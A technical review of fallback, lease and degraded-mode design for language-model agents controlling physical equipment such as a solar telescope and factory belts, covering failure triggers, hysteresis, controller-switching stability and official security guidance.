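Suppose the assembly agent holds a 60-second lease on the belt and renews it every 20 seconds. If the network splits, the agent may keep running the belt but has to bring it to a stop before the lease runs out. The orchestrator waits until the lease runs out and then gives the belt to another agent. This works without any contact between the orchestrator and the assembly agent, as long as their clocks roughly agree. If each clock may be wrong by up to one second, the orchestrator has to wait two seconds longer.

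A short lease frees the belt sooner but is easier to disrupt. Under the jamming pattern with a guaranteed longest wait of 21 seconds, an agent that tries to renew 20 seconds after its last success may not get through for another 21 seconds. A 60-second lease would outlast this 41-second gap, but with a 30-second lease the agent would lose the belt even though its messages still arrive in time for other purposes. Shorter leases also need more renewals, which add traffic to a network that may already be congested.

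Sharma and Shah propose limiting what an agent does offline according to the length of the lease and the risk of the task. A cut-off site could make low-risk decisions from stored rules, while high-risk ones wait for a central authority. They also insist that an agent must never treat an unreachable control service as permission to act without it.

*Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) sets a similar limit on what a fallback may give up. The fallback may reduce the range of tasks, the degree of automation or the freshness of the data, but it must never silently weaken safety, authorisation or the records needed for an audit. If the service that checks permissions fails, the operator should be able to tell afterwards whether a stored copy of the rules was still valid and allowed the restricted mode.

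Erman and colleagues also address actions that an agent repeats because it received no reply. An agent that orders a refill of blocks cannot tell whether the order or only the confirmation was lost. If it sends the order again under the same identifier, the receiver can recognise the duplicate and deliver only once. The paper describes a design and a plan for validating it. It leaves malicious attacks out of scope, but its rules about repeated actions would also help after jamming.

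### Four levels at a solar telescope

In *JW-ASTClaw*, Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of the few fallback chains for language-model agents that control real equipment. They designed it for field stations with unstable connections. Their system runs a solar telescope at the Ganyu station in China. One agent checks image quality, another monitors clouds, and a third looks for regions of the Sun where flares may start. A remote language model uses their advice to choose the next observation.

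| Level | When it applies | What makes the decisions | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation | Remote language model, with advice from the three agents | Under 5 seconds from a written command to its execution |
| 1 | The remote model is out of reach | Local language model, while the three agents only summarise their data | Under 0.1 seconds for the summaries; none given for the local model |
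| 2 | The local model fails too | The telescope's older rule-based scheduler | Under 0.5 seconds |
| 3 | Final fallback | A person | None given |

The steps down and up work as follows:

1. A monitoring program keeps testing whether the remote model answers. A test fails if no answer arrives within five seconds.
2. After three failures in a row, the system moves to level 1. The researchers give less than 60 seconds for the switch.
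3. If the local model fails as well, the rule-based scheduler takes over.
4. One successful call to the remote model returns the system to level 0.

The system changes level without a restart and logs the time of each change. At every level, other software checks commands against the telescope's physical limits before they reach the motors, and mechanical stops and fuses protect the telescope if those checks fail. An error by the local model should therefore waste observing time but not damage the telescope.

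Tong and colleagues argue that the system never becomes less capable than the old automation. The rule-based scheduler had run the telescope for two and a half years, so it is a credible minimum. However, it can only tell clear skies from cloudy ones and does not respond to flares, so during a long outage the telescope loses the abilities the agents added. The argument is weaker for the period before the system switches to the scheduler, when it may wait up to a minute for a remote model that does not respond, a delay the old scheduler never had.

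Level 1 is the least tested part of the chain. The station lacked the graphics hardware to run the local model, so the researchers have not compared the local model's decisions with the remote model's. Most of their tests replayed archived data to check how well the agents recognise clouds, active regions and wind damage to images. They give no figures for the quality of observations in a degraded mode, a defined state in which a system keeps running with reduced ability after a loss.

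This gap would matter more in regular operation, when the telescope is supposed to run on a physically isolated network with only the local model. Isolation would remove the remote link that an attacker could cut. But the telescope would then normally rely on a fallback that nobody has benchmarked, with only the old scheduler and a person as backups.

### When every third call succeeds

Three failures in a row are a good sign of a complete outage, but a partial outage may never produce them. If every third call succeeds, the fallback never starts, even though two thirds of calls fail. If a failed call takes five seconds and a successful one takes four, the system needs 14 seconds for each answer instead of four. An attacker could create this pattern by letting only every third call through. Tong and colleagues report no test with intermittent loss.

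Random losses cause a different problem. If each call fails independently with probability p, the average number of calls until three fail in a row is

(1 − p³) / (p³ · (1 − p))

When two thirds of calls fail, the system falls back after about seven calls. A single success then returns it to full mode, which takes three calls on average. It would therefore switch down and up again about once every ten calls for as long as the losses lasted.

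A trigger based on the failure rate avoids both problems. For example, a system could check its last ten calls, fall back when at least five have failed, and return to normal operation only when at least nine have succeeded. Requiring nine successes also delays the return.

| Situation, after a period without losses | Three failures in a row to leave, one success to return | Five failures in ten to leave, nine successes in ten to return |
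|---|---|---|
| Every call fails | Falls back after 3 calls | Falls back after 5 calls |
| Every third call succeeds | Never falls back | Falls back after 7 calls and stays there |
| Two thirds of calls fail at random | Falls back after about 7 calls, returns after about 3, and repeats | Falls back after about 8 calls and almost never returns |
| The link recovers after a complete outage | Returns after 1 call | Returns after 9 calls |
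| Share of calls an attacker must block to prevent a return | All | One in five |

The failure-rate rule reacts later to a complete outage, but a system can use both triggers and switch to its fallback when either one fires. Ordinary losses would rarely set off either. If 5 percent of calls fail at random, three consecutive calls all fail in about one of 8,000 cases, and five or more calls in a group of ten fail in about one of 16,000.

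The last row of the table shows the drawback of the stricter return rule. An attacker who blocks one call in five, at regular intervals, could hold the system in its fallback indefinitely, although 80 percent of the calls would succeed. If seven successes in ten were enough for a return, the attacker would have to block four calls in ten. The better setting depends on how much the plant loses in the fallback. A cautious return is acceptable for a telescope that misses a few flares, but an earlier one may be better for a factory that runs at half speed in its fallback.

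Control engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. Sharma and Shah include it in their proposal, along with circuit breakers, which temporarily stop a program from calling a failing service. They give no values for either, and suitable ones would differ between plants.

A short test message may get through a congested link even when a long prompt describing the whole plant times out. A monitor that counts the agent's real calls would detect those timeouts.

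### Why the return to normal is hard to certify

Ali and colleagues conclude that cloud assistance is most useful for slow, demanding tasks such as planning over long periods, coordinating fleets and training models. Fast, safety-critical loops usually need local control. They express the condition for moving a decision to the cloud as

Pr(τ ≤ T) ≥ 1 − ε

where τ is the total delay, T is the deadline and ε is the share of late answers the plant can accept. If a plant accepts one late answer in 1,000 and measures three, the cloud should supply only targets or limits that a local controller can use when it is available. Ali and colleagues advise against giving any safety-critical decision to a controller that works only through the cloud.

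They also advise engineers to size the fallback for the longest outage or attack the plant must tolerate, and to certify the switchover as well as the controllers before and after it. They describe certifying fallback transitions, and recovery when cloud services return after an attack, as a central open issue.

Switching between two controllers can be unstable even when each is stable on its own. Suppose a process has a temperature error x and a pressure error y, starting at x = 0 and y = 1. A step under the remote controller removes the pressure error but leaves a temperature error of 2y. A step under the local controller removes the temperature error but leaves a pressure error of 2x.

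| Step | Remote controller only | Local controller only | Remote and local in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x = 0, y = 1 | x = 0, y = 1 | x = 0, y = 1 |
| 1 | x = 2, y = 0 | x = 0, y = 0 | x = 2, y = 0 |
| 2 | x = 0, y = 0 | x = 0, y = 0 | x = 0, y = 4 |
| 3 | x = 0, y = 0 | x = 0, y = 0 | x = 8, y = 0 |
| 4 | x = 0, y = 0 | x = 0, y = 0 | x = 0, y = 16 |

Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps, but the error doubles every step when the two alternate. If each ran for at least two steps at a time, both errors would disappear, so a delay before returning to the normal controller can be necessary for stability. The example is artificial, but an intermittent link could cause this alternation in a system that returns to normal control after a single successful transmission.

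A remote controller may also reconnect with wrong information about the plant. Many controllers add up the error over time and increase their correction as the sum grows. If an oven stays 5 degrees too cold for a ten-minute outage, the sum reaches 3,000 degree-seconds. With a setting of 0.01 percentage points per degree-second, the controller's first command will add 30 percentage points of heating, even if the local fallback has already corrected the temperature. Engineers can prevent this by resetting the sum, requiring a fresh measurement before the first command, and limiting how far that command may differ from the local one.

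Researchers have made some progress on switching between controllers. Ali and colleagues cite a 2021 design by Skarin and Årzén that pairs two controllers and verifies the recovery paths between them, but list switching back to the normal controller at an acceptable cost among its remaining challenges.

Ali and colleagues ask researchers to report the fallback policy, its trigger, performance in the degraded mode, the rule for switching back, and the time and quality of recovery, so that designs can be compared. Tong and colleagues report the policy, the trigger, the switching time and the rule for switching back, but not performance in the degraded mode or the quality of recovery. Such gaps seem to be common. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic AI Meets Integrated Sensing and Communication*, checked representative studies of agents in radio networks against nine criteria, including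 recovery time, and found that no study reported more than one or two.

### Degraded modes in the Agent Operating System

Sharma and Shah go beyond a single chain by giving each task its own policy for how it degrades. Their examples include local fixed rules when remote models are unavailable, fewer permitted operations during an incident, and human review when the system's confidence in its results drops. A customer-support assistant might give a limited answer in a situation where a safety-critical controller would halt.

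They require the system to record that it is in a degraded mode and to prevent anyone from mistaking that mode for normal operation. In the example plant, the orchestrator could otherwise keep sending complex orders to a station agent that can follow only fixed rules. The agent would reject them or time out, and the orchestrator might exclude a station that could still handle simple work.

Each recovery attempt also has limits on retries, time, cost and authority, which keep the retries themselves from becoming a flood. Sharma and Shah judge a recovery by its correctness as well as its speed, so a quick switch to a backup counts as a failure if it breaks a rule or repeats a physical action.

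The Agent Operating System is a proposal, and its designers say they have not yet tested it empirically on a large scale. Their planned evaluation includes experiments with partitions, outdated information and withdrawn permissions. The degraded modes have no thresholds or timings yet, so an engineer could use them as a checklist but would have to work out the values for each machine.

### What official guidance advises

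The most specific official advice on agents that lose a service is in guidance on agentic AI that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that systems be "fail-safe by default", meaning that agents stop and refer the problem to a human reviewer when the situation is uncertain. They also recommend graceful degradation, in which agents keep some functions running when others fail.

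These two recommendations suit different machines. Stopping and asking a person is right for the conveyor belt but would be dangerous for the reactor's cooling pump if the agent controlled it directly. The agencies leave operators to decide which approach to use for each task. They also advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would keep language-model agents away from the pump.

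In the same guidance, the agencies also recommend that agents delegate tasks only with an explicit expiry time and a record of who granted which permissions. They advise operators to interrupt tasks that run too long, which helps against requests designed to exhaust a language model.

Some security advice for agents would make an outage worse unless the plant prepares for it. This includes advice to check every request at run time with a central service, and to have several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions. During a network partition, an agent may be unable to reach the central service or the approvers. The plant therefore has to decide beforehand which actions agents may take offline and for how long, and leave urgent protective actions to controllers that need no approval.

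For industrial plants, the agencies refer readers to the joint guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA and its partners published in December 2025. An independent safety system of the kind NIST's guide describes can stop a belt or run a reactor's shutdown sequence even if every agent is out of contact.

Formal standards are further behind. Ali and colleagues say that IEC 62443, the international series on industrial control system security, and IEC 61508, which covers functional safety, apply to cloud-assisted control, but none of the standards they discuss was written for a control loop that runs through the cloud. Engineers still have no agreed way to translate evidence about a fallback into IEC 62443 security levels or IEC 61508 safety levels, or to certify the handover of control between the cloud and the plant.
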